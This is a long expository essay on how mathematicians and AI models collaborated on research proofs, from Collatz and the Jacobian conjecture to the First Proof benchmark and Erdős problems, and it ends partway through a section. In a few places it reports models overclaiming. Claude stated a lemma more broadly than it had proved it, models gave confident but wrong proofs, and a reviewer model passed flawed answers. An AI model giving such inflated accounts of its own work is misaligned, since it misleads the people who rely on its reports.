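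The model wrote the first proof, which contained a calculation mistake that Ryu corrected. On the third night, the model made a small leap that "looked different" and made the argument work. After a single prompt, it then extended the result from continuous motion to Nesterov's actual step-by-step method. Ryu checked the proof more than three times and then had a student verify it. The new part was about a page long.

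Ryu kept a growing prompt of the intermediate steps that had turned out to be correct. By editing it, Ryu could influence what the model tried next without suggesting any mathematics. Ryu compared the work to running a maze while keeping a map of it in mind, and estimated that ChatGPT made the running three to ten times faster. That figure is only an impression, because there was no comparison with Ryu doing the same work without ChatGPT.

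Without the messages, it is hard to tell where the leap on the third night came from. In Aaronson's case, the blog post says only that he explained why an answer was wrong, but his prompts contain a specific argument that the answer had to depend on the size of the matrix. Ryu's corrections may have included similar hints, or they may have been no more than "this line is wrong".

### One person and two models on the Collatz conjecture

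The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for starting numbers up to at least 2⁶⁸, but it was still open in April 2026.

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, worked on the Collatz conjecture from February to April 2026 with Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4 Thinking. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (Chang, 2026) states on its front page that it does not prove the conjecture. Chang does claim 630 formal results from about 1,014 scripts, but most of the results concern typical numbers or averages rather than every number. Chang also presents a "Paradigm Exhaustion Theorem", according to which every known way of getting from "almost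 all numbers" to "all numbers" fails for this problem, and supports it with a list of 29 approaches. The list may be a useful survey, but it isn't a theorem, because "every known way" isn't a mathematical object.

The central claim is a reduction, a proof that the Collatz conjecture follows from a simpler statement about how often a sequence visits a certain small set of remainders. Chang calls this rate R, where R = 1 means as often as chance, and defines a "memory supply" as −log₂ R. The simpler statement is that the supply is always below 2.989, which Chang describes as equivalent to R being below 1.

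Having R below 1 is not equivalent to having a supply below 2.989. A sequence that visits the set exactly as often as chance has R = 1 and a supply of 0, so it meets only the second condition. A sequence that rarely visits the set, say with R = 0.05, has a supply of about 4.3 and fails the second condition, although by Chang's reasoning it should be harmless. The proof of the reduction has the same gap, since it infers a supply below 2.989 directly from a supply above zero. Neither Chang nor either model corrected this by the sixth version, so the reduction, as printed, is not proved.

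The record of who did what is more valuable than the mathematics, because few authors have logged a collaboration at this length. Chang describes the three roles by version of the paper:

| Phase | Chang | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1–2 | Chose the problem and restricted it to odd numbers | Calculated, wrote code, drafted proofs | Checked individual steps |
| Version 3 | Carried proposals between the models and chose among them | Found the small set of remainders and tested it | Proposed treating the problem in terms of information |
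| Version 4 | Introduced a log of corrections so that Claude would stop repeating old errors | Proved how soon a sequence can return to the set | Criticized Claude's claims over four rounds |
| Version 5 | Suggested a second route, warned that it might be circular, and decided when to stop | Searched for a sequence that never reaches 1 | Diagnosed the circularity |
| Version 6 | Ordered a change to another method | Carried it out | Cross-checked the calculations |

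Chang also gives percentages for two days in April: Claude 37%, GPT 30% and Chang 33%. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. They are a revised estimate that includes credit for strategic direction (75% Chang) and for identifying dead ends (65% Chang). Weighting those two categories differently would change the split. Chang directed the analysis that produced the numbers and presents them as an illustration of a late stage, not as a total for the project.

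Chang's main conclusion is that the models never initiated a strategic change of course. They did find many local faults. For example, Claude refuted one of GPT's conjectures by computation and pointed out that its own earlier claim to have proved convergence was overstated. But Chang reserves the term "dead-end identification" for the judgment that an approach should no longer be the main one and that effort should go elsewhere. Only Chang could redirect the effort, because Chang carried the messages between the models and authorized each program of work. Under that definition, the person will nearly always be credited with steering. When GPT showed that one method was hopeless and Chang then sent Claude to try another, it would be just as fair to credit GPT with the change.

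Chang caught the worst error in the log. Claude had proved a lemma about the gaps between certain "bursts" in a sequence, but only for bursts that end in one particular way, and had then stated it for all of them. GPT checked the algebra and passed it. Chang asked whether every burst really ended that way, and a short computation found a counterexample starting from the number 3. Asking the question took little number theory, but it required someone to doubt the scope of the claim as well as its steps.

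### Tao and the Jacobian counterexample

The fourth record differs from the others because the result already existed. Ott-Heinrich Keller gave the Jacobian conjecture its modern form in 1939, and Smithsonian Magazine traces an earlier version to Ludwig Kraus in 1884. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return as many new ones, each computed from the inputs by a polynomial. The map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume nearby. Where the determinant isn't zero, no two nearby inputs give the same output, so the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

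Alpöge's counterexample takes in three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0), and so do (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4). Three inputs share one output, so the output doesn't determine the input. A reader can check this by hand. For the first input, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote about it.

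Ramos and colleagues record that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so the original goal came from neither Alpöge nor Tao. In a post the day after the announcement, Tao tried to understand why the map works. He calculated that a determinant built from polynomials of degree seven could have degree 18, in which case 1,329 coefficients would have to cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map's three polynomials have 360 in total, and something in the map's structure had to be causing the cancellation.

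Tao explained the three colliding inputs using polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial L = az + bw by a quadratic polynomial Q = cz² + dzw + ew², where z and w are now just the variables, gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any one of them can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q, so there are three ways to get the same cubic.

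The pair L and Q has five coefficients, and two conditions bring these down to three dimensions:

1. a²e − abd + cb² = 1. The left side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root. Keeping it at 1 keeps their roots apart, so after a small change it is still clear which root of the cubic belongs to L. Nearby inputs can't collide.
2. ad + bc = 1. This fixes one coefficient of the cubic.

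The remaining task is to show that the solutions of these two equations form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. If a isn't zero, then a, b and c determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations reduce to cb² = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Tao then showed with explicit coordinates that the two cases fit together smoothly. He calls this last step a "miracle" and admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

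In *Brute intelligence*, the blogger benn calls Tao's shared ChatGPT conversation, *Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*, "long and nauseatingly dense" and quotes two of Tao's questions from it. In one, Tao had noticed that rescaling x also rescales the three outputs, each by its own power. This seemed to turn the three-dimensional determinant into a kind of twisted two-dimensional one, and Tao asked whether there was a general theory of such things and why the map used those particular powers. In the other, Tao could see why the determinant was simple in five dimensions and asked why it stayed simple after the reduction to three. "I would have expected some sort of Schur's complement type operation to appear," Tao wrote, referring to a standard way of turning a large determinant into a smaller one.

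Each of these questions contains an observation, a guess about what kind of explanation would be natural, and a request to confirm or replace the guess. One reader who went through the chat counted four replies in which ChatGPT qualified or corrected what Tao had suggested, but couldn't judge whether the corrections were right. Later Tao asked ChatGPT to look for a geometric explanation of the last step that avoided coordinates. The post still uses coordinates there, so whatever ChatGPT proposed did not satisfy him.

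The question about determinants isn't in the post either. Tao follows the roots of the polynomials to show that nearby inputs don't collide, which avoids having to reduce a determinant from five dimensions to three. It is hard to say who had the central idea of the explanation. Tao acknowledges that someone else had already explained the example in geometric terms, and describes the post as an attempt to write that explanation with less algebraic geometry. In a single sentence at the end, Tao discloses using a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

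### Do experts steer while models execute?

| Record | Who set the goal | Where the decisive idea came from | What the person rejected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Aaronson | The model | Bounds that ignored the matrix size | Nine prompts, half an hour to the function |
| Ryu | Ryu | The model | A miscalculation and several dead ends | Three evenings |
| Chang | Chang | Mixed, and no proof of the conjecture | A false lemma and several routes | Hundreds of iterations over about three months |
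| Tao | Tao, for the explanation | An earlier explanation, which Tao reworked | A coordinate-free account of the last step | One long chat |

The goals column overstates the case for human steering. In a chat, the person always sends the first message and decides when to stop, so even a passive user will appear to have set the goal and ended the work. Better evidence of steering would come from the middle of the conversation, where either party can redirect the other.

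Influence ran both ways in these conversations. Aaronson expected to need results from approximation theory that dealt directly with matrices, but the model found an ordinary rational function that would do, which surprised him and changed the plan of the proof. Chang dropped a method because GPT had shown that it failed. The experts also changed the direction of the models' work. Aaronson's objection about the size of the matrix ruled out a family of answers, and Ryu repeatedly redirected ChatGPT when it reached a dead end. The experts did steer, but "executing" understates the model's part, since Aaronson's proof depends on the function it found.

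A fifth conversation, from the same week as Tao's, fits poorly with the idea that the person has to be an expert who asks good questions. Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture that was about thirty years old. He opened the chat with the instruction "You should do a breakthrough". His next three messages, which benn reproduces, told the model to continue, then to continue with a clear strategy, and finally that there had been enough partial results and it was time for a complete counterexample. In the discussion under lukebuehler's comment, a reader noted that ChatGPT worked for 88 minutes on the last message before it produced the counterexample.

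Rybin uses every message to steer, deciding what to work on and when to stop, but never mentions which mathematics to use. Rybin still needed to know that the conjecture existed, and benn adds that judging the answer took a highly trained mathematician. But that expertise is used before and after the conversation, so it would leave almost no trace in the transcript.

Tao and Rybin may have used ChatGPT so differently largely because they wanted different things. Rybin wanted a counterexample, and ChatGPT could test its own attempts and keep going. Tao wanted an explanation, and only he could tell ChatGPT when he understood it. This would explain why Tao, a leading mathematician, had to type so much more than Rybin. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on two people, two problems and one chat each.

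The age of the model matters too. When Ryu tried to schedule a baseball season with an early ChatGPT in 2023, the model left out constraints. Later models solved the same kind of problem reliably. In September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He has since become a regular user. Aaronson had tried similar problems a year before the QMA proof, with much worse results. In September 2025 he thought a model could get an expert unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper. Rybin's four messages came ten months later. Much of the steering in the two 2025 records was correcting mistakes, which people should need to do less with better models.

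Fortune (2026) went further and described mathematicians as "relegated to the role of shepherd", watching AI close one question after another. That description fits Rybin's chat better than Tao's, because Tao asked the model for a general theory of twisted Jacobians.

The choice of cases also makes the experts look more successful, because three of the four records describe a conversation that went well, and the people in them had good reason to publish. Sam Hopkins, who commented under Aaronson's post, had tried the same thing several times. After a few rounds of correction much like Aaronson's, the chat had usually "gone totally off the rails", with hidden bugs that took a long time to find. Hopkins had also tried using a second chatbot as a reviewer, with limited success. Nikolov's few successes came when a proof depended on a standard trick that Nikolov didn't know or hadn't thought of,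 which is also roughly what happened to Aaronson. An expert can therefore steer carefully and still fail if the model doesn't come up with the right trick.

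## What is left for people to do when the model works mostly alone?

Dmitry Rybin's four messages contained no mathematics, but Rybin stayed in the chat and kept telling ChatGPT to continue. In two of the four cases below, a single prompt produced the whole proof. People still did a good deal of work, but mostly before the prompt or after the answer, where a transcript is least likely to record it.

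### Ten questions with hidden answers

In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set out to test whether AI systems can solve research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". On 5 February 2026 they published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They already had a proof of each, about five pages or less, and none of the proofs had appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them at the end of 13 February, so everyone else had about a week to work on the questions.

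Problem 6 is about networks of points and connections. A group of points is ε-light if the connections inside it amount, in a precise algebraic sense, to no more than a fraction ε of the whole network. The problem is to determine whether there is a constant c such that every network has an ε-light group containing at least a fraction cε of its points.

Before anyone else typed a prompt, the organizers tried about 20 questions on Google and OpenAI models and kept ten. They wanted questions that the models could restate correctly from one page and for which the models found no earlier answer in the literature. The test covers only the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has decided what the question is. It doesn't cover choosing questions or inventing new definitions and theories.

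In the organizers' own tests, the models gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American. The answers were not completely secret, because a proof nearly identical to the one for Problem 9 already existed and an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for Problem 1. The models still couldn't fill in the gaps in that sketch.

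A proof counted as a solution only if people supplied none of its mathematical ideas and did not help isolate the core of the problem. The organizers asked entrants for complete transcripts, but they acknowledge in *First Proof Second Batch* that they enforced no rules and graded nothing in this first batch. The second batch, a stricter test, followed in June.

### Aletheia's two prompts

Google DeepMind entered its agent Aletheia in FirstProof and published a human-AI interaction card with four entries. The team pasted in each problem exactly as the organizers had written it, and Aletheia responded (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). The team then put that response into a second, fixed prompt, and the model Gemini 3 Deep Think replied.

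Most of the work took place inside Aletheia's response. The agent's generator writes a candidate proof and its verifier checks it, and the two go back and forth until a proof passes or the agent gives up. In the second prompt, the team asked Gemini to act as a peer reviewer and leave the proof alone if it was correct, rewrite it if it was fixable, or reject it if it was wrong. The team sent no other messages, not even to ask what an unclear step meant.

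The team ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on different Gemini models. Both answered the same six problems. At least two academic mathematicians, some with ties to Google, judged the answers to each problem. The table shows their verdicts alongside OpenAI's late-February assessment of its own entry.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | No answer | Not claimed |
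| 2 | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| 3 | No answer | No answer | Not claimed |
| 4 | No answer | No answer | Probably correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | Probably correct |
| 6 | No answer | No answer | Probably correct |
| 7 | Seriously flawed | Correct | Not claimed |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts | Not claimed |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Probably correct |
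| 10 | Correct | Correct | Probably correct |

By majority opinion, Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, and the experts were unanimous on five of those. Problem 8 asks whether certain surfaces made of flat pieces can always be smoothed, and two of the seven experts thought B's proof was incomplete. Nobody found an error in it, but it only sketched how the smoothing at the corners continues along the edges, and the experts disagreed about whether a proof with that gap in detail was "publishable after minor revisions".

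Gemini's review was fairly lenient. It rejected one answer, B's attempt at Problem 3, and passed twelve, three of which the experts rejected. Gemini had rewritten one of those three, A's proof for Problem 7, without removing the flaw. The proof used a symmetry that pairs up the parts of a shape to conclude that a certain count must be even, but that step requires assuming that the shape is finite in a suitable sense. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also treats A's proof as invalid and B's as valid.

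The people also had trouble judging the answers. The team emailed its answers to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, with provisional verdicts, and later reversed three of the verdicts. It had guessed that B's correct proof for Problem 7 was wrong, because the proof arrived late and few team members knew the area. It had accepted A's answer to Problem 8 after quick appraisals, and it had marked a correct answer to Problem 10 as wrong because of a miscommunication.

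The card also leaves out a choice that affected the score. Version A solved four problems and version B solved five, so someone had to pick the right version to reach six. Choosing at random would have given four and a half on average. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human selection offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" and that their choice of preferred solutions "draws upon our own expertise".

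### OpenAI's less tidy week

OpenAI used a model that was still in training, and its staff were more involved. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on a proof, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of it. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.

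Suggesting that the model retry a strategy may take only a few words, but it requires mathematical judgment. The model had already come up with the strategy, so the person added no new idea, but did decide which unfinished attempt deserved more time. This comes close to helping the model isolate the core of the problem, which the organizers had forbidden.

It is hard to say how close, because the researchers kept no clear record of the transcripts, as The Stack reported. OpenAI later published an appendix of prompts and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions". This reconstruction shows the kind of thing people typed, but not how often or whether it came just before a breakthrough. OpenAI concedes that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

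OpenAI also lowered its count of solved problems to five. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had announced "at least six solutions", including one for Problem 2, but OpenAI concluded that this proof was wrong after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The Sociable reports that the count was five and then six, but OpenAI's post and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* agree that six came first.

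The five proofs came from more than one version of the model. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that it solved Problems 9 and 10 over the first weekend and at least three more as its training continued. Aletheia had no answer for two of the five, Problems 4 and 6. Together, the two systems solved eight of the ten problems, but only three of those were solved by both.

### Liam Price's single prompt

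On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem from a website that lists open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told Scientific American. He was trying Erdős problems on the AI, as he sometimes did.

The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member a gets a score of 1/(a log a), using the natural logarithm, and these three scores add up to about 0.16. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every number in a primitive set is large, the total can't be much more than 1. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the best known limit, about 1.399.

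A commenter copied out Price's prompt in pr337h4m's discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In it, Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of its ability to find new and creative proofs, and asked for a full proof or disproof. Price then stated the problem and added a reminder that the argument might need creative elements. Price therefore supplied instructions but no mathematics beyond the problem itself, which Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes as entering the problem "without other information". GPT-5.4 Pro worked for 80 minutes and returned a proof.

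The idea behind it is to start from a very large number and keep dividing by a randomly chosen factor that is a power of a single prime. Each factor's chance of being chosen is proportional to its weight, which is the logarithm of its prime. From 12, for example, the possible factors are 2, 4 and 3, with weights log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12. The chance of dividing by 3 is therefore log 3/log 12, or about 44%, and the chance is about 28% for each of 2 and 4.

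Every number on such a path divides all the earlier ones, so a path can meet a primitive set at most once. With suitable starting points, the chance that a path visits a large number n is almost exactly 1/(n log n). The set's total score is then almost exactly the chance that a path meets it, which can't be more than 1.

Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realized it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to understand its argument. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened the proof.

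In May, Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others published a full account, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). They describe the method as "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro". They also use it to prove a second conjecture from 1966, about long chains of numbers that each divide the next, and to give a shorter proof of a theorem from Lichtman's doctoral thesis. In a blog post of the same title, Tao (2026) calls the work an effort to "digest and document" what had happened. Alexeev and colleagues acknowledge various levels of AI help with several of the results.

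Arb Research, a research firm, also tested whether the first success was a fluke by running GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and asking it not to search the internet. According to a commenter on Bloom's web page *Erdős Problem #1196*, eight runs produced a claimed proof. Almost all of them used random chains of divisors, though none emphasized the particular weights in Price's proof. The commenter had only read them quickly, so the eight proofs are unverified. Even so, the reruns suggest that the model could find a route to the answer fairly reliably without Price.

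### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve.

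Erdős found a better way to use a grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, a point well inside has only four neighbors at distance 1, but it has twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those twelve neighbors one unit away. With better choices than 25, the number of pairs one unit apart grows slightly faster than the number of points, n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he expected the number of pairs to eventually stay below n^(1+δ). The model found arrangements that reach n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, for infinitely many values of n.

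The model did this by replacing the ordinary grid with grids from larger number systems, which have many dimensions, and then flattening them onto the plane. Mathematicians had reasons not to try this. The natural generalization is to choose one number system and let the grid grow, but Will Sawin of Princeton calculated that this gives Erdős's old result whichever system you choose. The model instead kept the size of the numbers bounded and let the number system grow. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto had once looked for a counterexample and thought of doing this, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

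People contributed little at the start. According to Scientific American, OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its staff asked whether Erdős was right. The model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. The paper calls this edited file the "AI proof".

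Scientific American reported that no outside expert saw the model's original output. The experts saw an edited version of its reasoning, and OpenAI has published an abridged one. This limits what the experts' observations can establish. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, noticed that a significant majority of the thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. He took this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a preference for constructions. But the proportion could be different in the full text if the editors cut mostly failed attempts to prove the conjecture. Shankar also identified the paragraph where the crucial idea appears, an observation that depends much less on what was cut.

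The mathematicians then simplified the argument. The model had balanced several primes against the size of the number system, and Sawin saw that one prime was enough. In the simplified proof, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is very small but enough for a disproof. Sawin later raised it to 0.014.

### Which of the human tasks were necessary?

People chose the problems in all four cases, but that is weak evidence that people have to. Price picked a problem without knowing its history, and OpenAI tried a whole collection. Daniel Litt of Toronto, who checked the unit distance proof, observes in the *Remarks* that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trawling through problem lists. The people who made those lists had already done most of the judging of what was worth solving. Erdős had asked the questions decades earlier, and in April Thomas Bloom had put the unit distance problem in a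 top ten on the Erdős problems website. None of the laboratories reports asking a model to find a worthwhile question itself, so these cases don't show whether one could.

There is better evidence that wording matters. Experts found Problem 5 of First Proof ambiguous, and Aletheia B went wrong because it gave a technical term an outdated meaning. A more precise question would probably have prevented that. Price's prompt also asked for creativity, but it is less clear whether this helped, since nobody has published a comparison with and without those lines. Asking for a "proof or disproof" may have been more useful, because most experts believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and someone who shared that belief could easily have asked only for a proof.

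People also decided how much computing to pay for, and the amount affected the results. On Problem 7, which one of the organizers had listed as open in a 2023 book, Aletheia used about ten times more computation than the team had ever seen it use. The team also stopped a third version of the agent after two problems to save money. After the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing. But a program could apply a spending rule, so a person may not have to make this decision.

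A person's judgment can replace some of the computing, though. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff solved Problem 10 with the publicly available Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling its answers and combining the best parts. Their solution was as efficient as Aletheia's best one and took much less computation to find.

Selecting outputs is the human task most likely to have been necessary, at least in First Proof. Without it, Aletheia would have scored four or five instead of six, and Gemini's own review had passed both the good and the bad answers. OpenAI's staff also selected outputs, but the company hasn't said how many attempts it discarded, so nobody can calculate how much that added. Price and the unit distance team did not have to choose among several answers to the same question, but they did choose which results to announce. That choice affects how impressive the record looks but not whether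 a proof is right.

Specialists were needed to judge what was new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard points out in the *Remarks* that the unit distance paper failed to cite closely related ideas in earlier work. A human author who left them out might not have known about them, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of that literature. In Price's case, Barreto recognized that the proof was worth an expert's attention. The models did not do these things, but that doesn't show that they couldn't have. When people later asked, models did take on some of this work. A commenter on Bloom's page asked GPT-5.4 Pro to trace where the ideas in its proof had come from, though another commenter found the answer inconclusive on the most important steps. At someone else's request, Gemini reviewed the literature behind the Arb Research proofs and connected them to earlier work on the prime factors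 of random numbers.

Explaining was more important for Price's proof than for the unit distance disproof. Lichtman needed to work out what ChatGPT was trying to say before others could use it. Shankar found the unit distance proof "quite well written up", although people had already edited it by then. Bloom considers the original completely valid and the human version a significant improvement. The human version let readers check the proof in a few pages, though the original was enough to show that Erdős was wrong. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that fewer people would have been willing to check the details of a somewhat longer argument.

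## Who checks the work, and how are errors caught?

AI models produce proofs much faster than people can check them, and many of the proofs are wrong. The best record of how these errors are found is *Early evidence of vibe proving with consumer LLMs*, from a group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Vibe-proving means developing a theorem by chatting with a model. The group published seven ChatGPT conversations and four drafts of the proof, so a reader can follow a mistake from one draft to the next.

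### Four drafts of one proof

The problem concerns a random process with four states in a ring. At each step, the process either stays where it is or moves on to the next state. A four-by-four matrix holds the probabilities, and its eigenvalues describe how the process settles down. Some of these eigenvalues are complex numbers, a + bi. In 2024 André Ran and Zhixuan Emily Teng conjectured that they all lie on one side of the curve G(a, b) = 0, where

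G(a, b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b²

For example, a process that always moves on has the eigenvalue i. Here a = 0 and b = 1, so G = 1 − 1 = 0, and the eigenvalue lies exactly on the curve.

The group wanted to go beyond the conjecture and prove exactly which complex numbers can occur as eigenvalues. They pointed ChatGPT to a method from 1946, and it adapted the method to this problem. The adapted method turns a candidate eigenvalue into four angles that add up to 360°. Each angle has to lie between two limits, m and M, and the values of a certain function at the four angles have to add up to zero. The candidate can occur if the smallest possible sum of these values is zero or less and the largest is zero or more. The sum is smallest when the four angles are equal, which gives the condition a + b ≤ 1. It is largest when the angles are as unequal as the limits allow, which gives the curve.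 Most of the errors were in the second half of the argument.

| Fault | Where | Who found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal gap in the argument for the largest total | First plan | ChatGPT, when asked for a very critical review | Version A treats two cases separately |
| Angles in the wrong quadrant | Version A | Unclear | Conventions for the angles |
| Backwards inequality in Lemma 2 | Version A | Unclear | Only use angles close to the limit |
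| Missing algebra | Version A | Unclear | Version D writes it out |
| Three unstated conditions in Lemma 4 | Expanded draft of the lemma | ChatGPT, in a separate conversation | Extra lines stating them |

Lemma 2 covers the case where the total can grow without limit. The proof moves one angle up towards M and divides the remainder equally among the other three, which must also stay below M. Version A's justification was that each of the three is at most (360° − M)/3, but each is larger than that whenever the first angle is below M. The proof still works if the first angle is close enough to M. If M is 96°, for example, a first angle of 95° leaves about 88.3° for each of the others, which is below M, but a first angle of 70° leaves about 96.7°, which is too large.

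The group says Version B contains this repair, but the printed Version B has the same backwards inequality as Version A. A reader therefore can't rely on the group's summary of the repairs without checking the drafts.

Lemma 4 took a disproportionate share of the time. The group wrote it out in very small steps and opened a new conversation just to look for sign errors and misplaced angles. ChatGPT largely confirmed the argument but found conditions that earlier drafts had left unstated. One was that both sides of an inequality need the right signs before squaring. For example, −3 < 2, but squaring both sides gives 9 > 4. Another concerned the range of a, which Versions A and B give as a < 1/6 when G ≤ 0. But G = 0 at a = 1/6 and b² = 11/36, so the condition should be a ≤ 1/6.

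It is hard to tell who found the faults in Version A. Verbeken and colleagues list error detection among the human contributions, but they also describe one transcript as a referee's review of Version A that lists the same faults. The group hadn't saved its earliest conversations, which were with ChatGPT-5.1, so it repeated the prompts with ChatGPT-5.2. The newer model found the fatal gap in the first plan, but that doesn't show how the group first learned of it.

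People decided which objections to take seriously. After the major gaps were closed, further requests for harsh criticism mostly produced complaints about style and some false alarms. When the proof needed a repair, the group asked for one in several separate conversations and kept only the repairs it could verify. Rewriting one part of the proof sometimes brought back errors elsewhere, so the group rechecked whatever depended on each change. Three of the authors reviewed the final proof, and nobody formalized it in Lean.

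VUB's press release about the study, *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, says that ChatGPT "could independently solve" the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the group's own account. A follow-up, *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (2026), extends the theorem to rings of any length with a separately developed argument. This adds some evidence that the four-state theorem is right, although the two studies have authors in common.

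### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website. Aletheia's built-in verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what people found when they read those answers.

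| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No potentially correct answer | 488 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct, by finding a solution already in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but someone had already published a solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 5 |

People could grade 200 of the 212 answers that the verifier passed, and 68.5% of those were wrong. The verifier still saved a great deal of work, since the team could not have read all 700 answers. But the team does not report how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

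Most of the first human graders weren't experts in the relevant areas. They worked quickly, which may have made them less accurate, and narrowed the pool to 27 candidates for specialists to examine. The specialists consulted outsiders when a proof was correct but might not be new.

The 50 correct but irrelevant answers often relied on a mistake in the problem's wording or on the wrong one of two accepted meanings of a term. Many were trivial, but Aletheia's answer to problem 75 correctly solved a hard question. Bloom's website had copied that question accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then explained that Erdős himself had written it down wrongly.

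Searching the literature took longer than checking the proofs. The team at one point thought it had nine new solutions, but further searching reduced that to five. Problem 1089 had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors didn't seem to realize they had solved an Erdős problem. The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure Aletheia hadn't copied the three solutions it had rediscovered. But reading the logs can't rule out that the model absorbed an argument during training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

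*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia merely located, and the 700 include problems that someone had already solved. Counting only the five new results gives 0.7%, but the 700 still include those solved problems. The specialists judged that none of the five was worth a research paper on its own.

### First Proof's second batch

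The graders of the Erdős answers knew that Aletheia had written all of them, but the referees for the second batch of First Proof, in June 2026, didn't know which system had written each answer. The organizers also ran every system themselves this time. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten unpublished research problems without human help.

The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a fixed prompt and three programs that university teams had built around commercial models. The team behind one of these programs, ProofCouncil, included Johannes Schmitt and Liam Price, whose AI-assisted proofs appear in earlier sections.

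The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each answer to two or three specialists. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the answers. The organizers then settled on one grade per answer and published the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

An answer with a mathematical error needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust an expert to fix it without seeing the result. Otherwise it needed major revisions or was beyond saving. A correct proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The decisions in *First Proof Second Batch* add up as follows:

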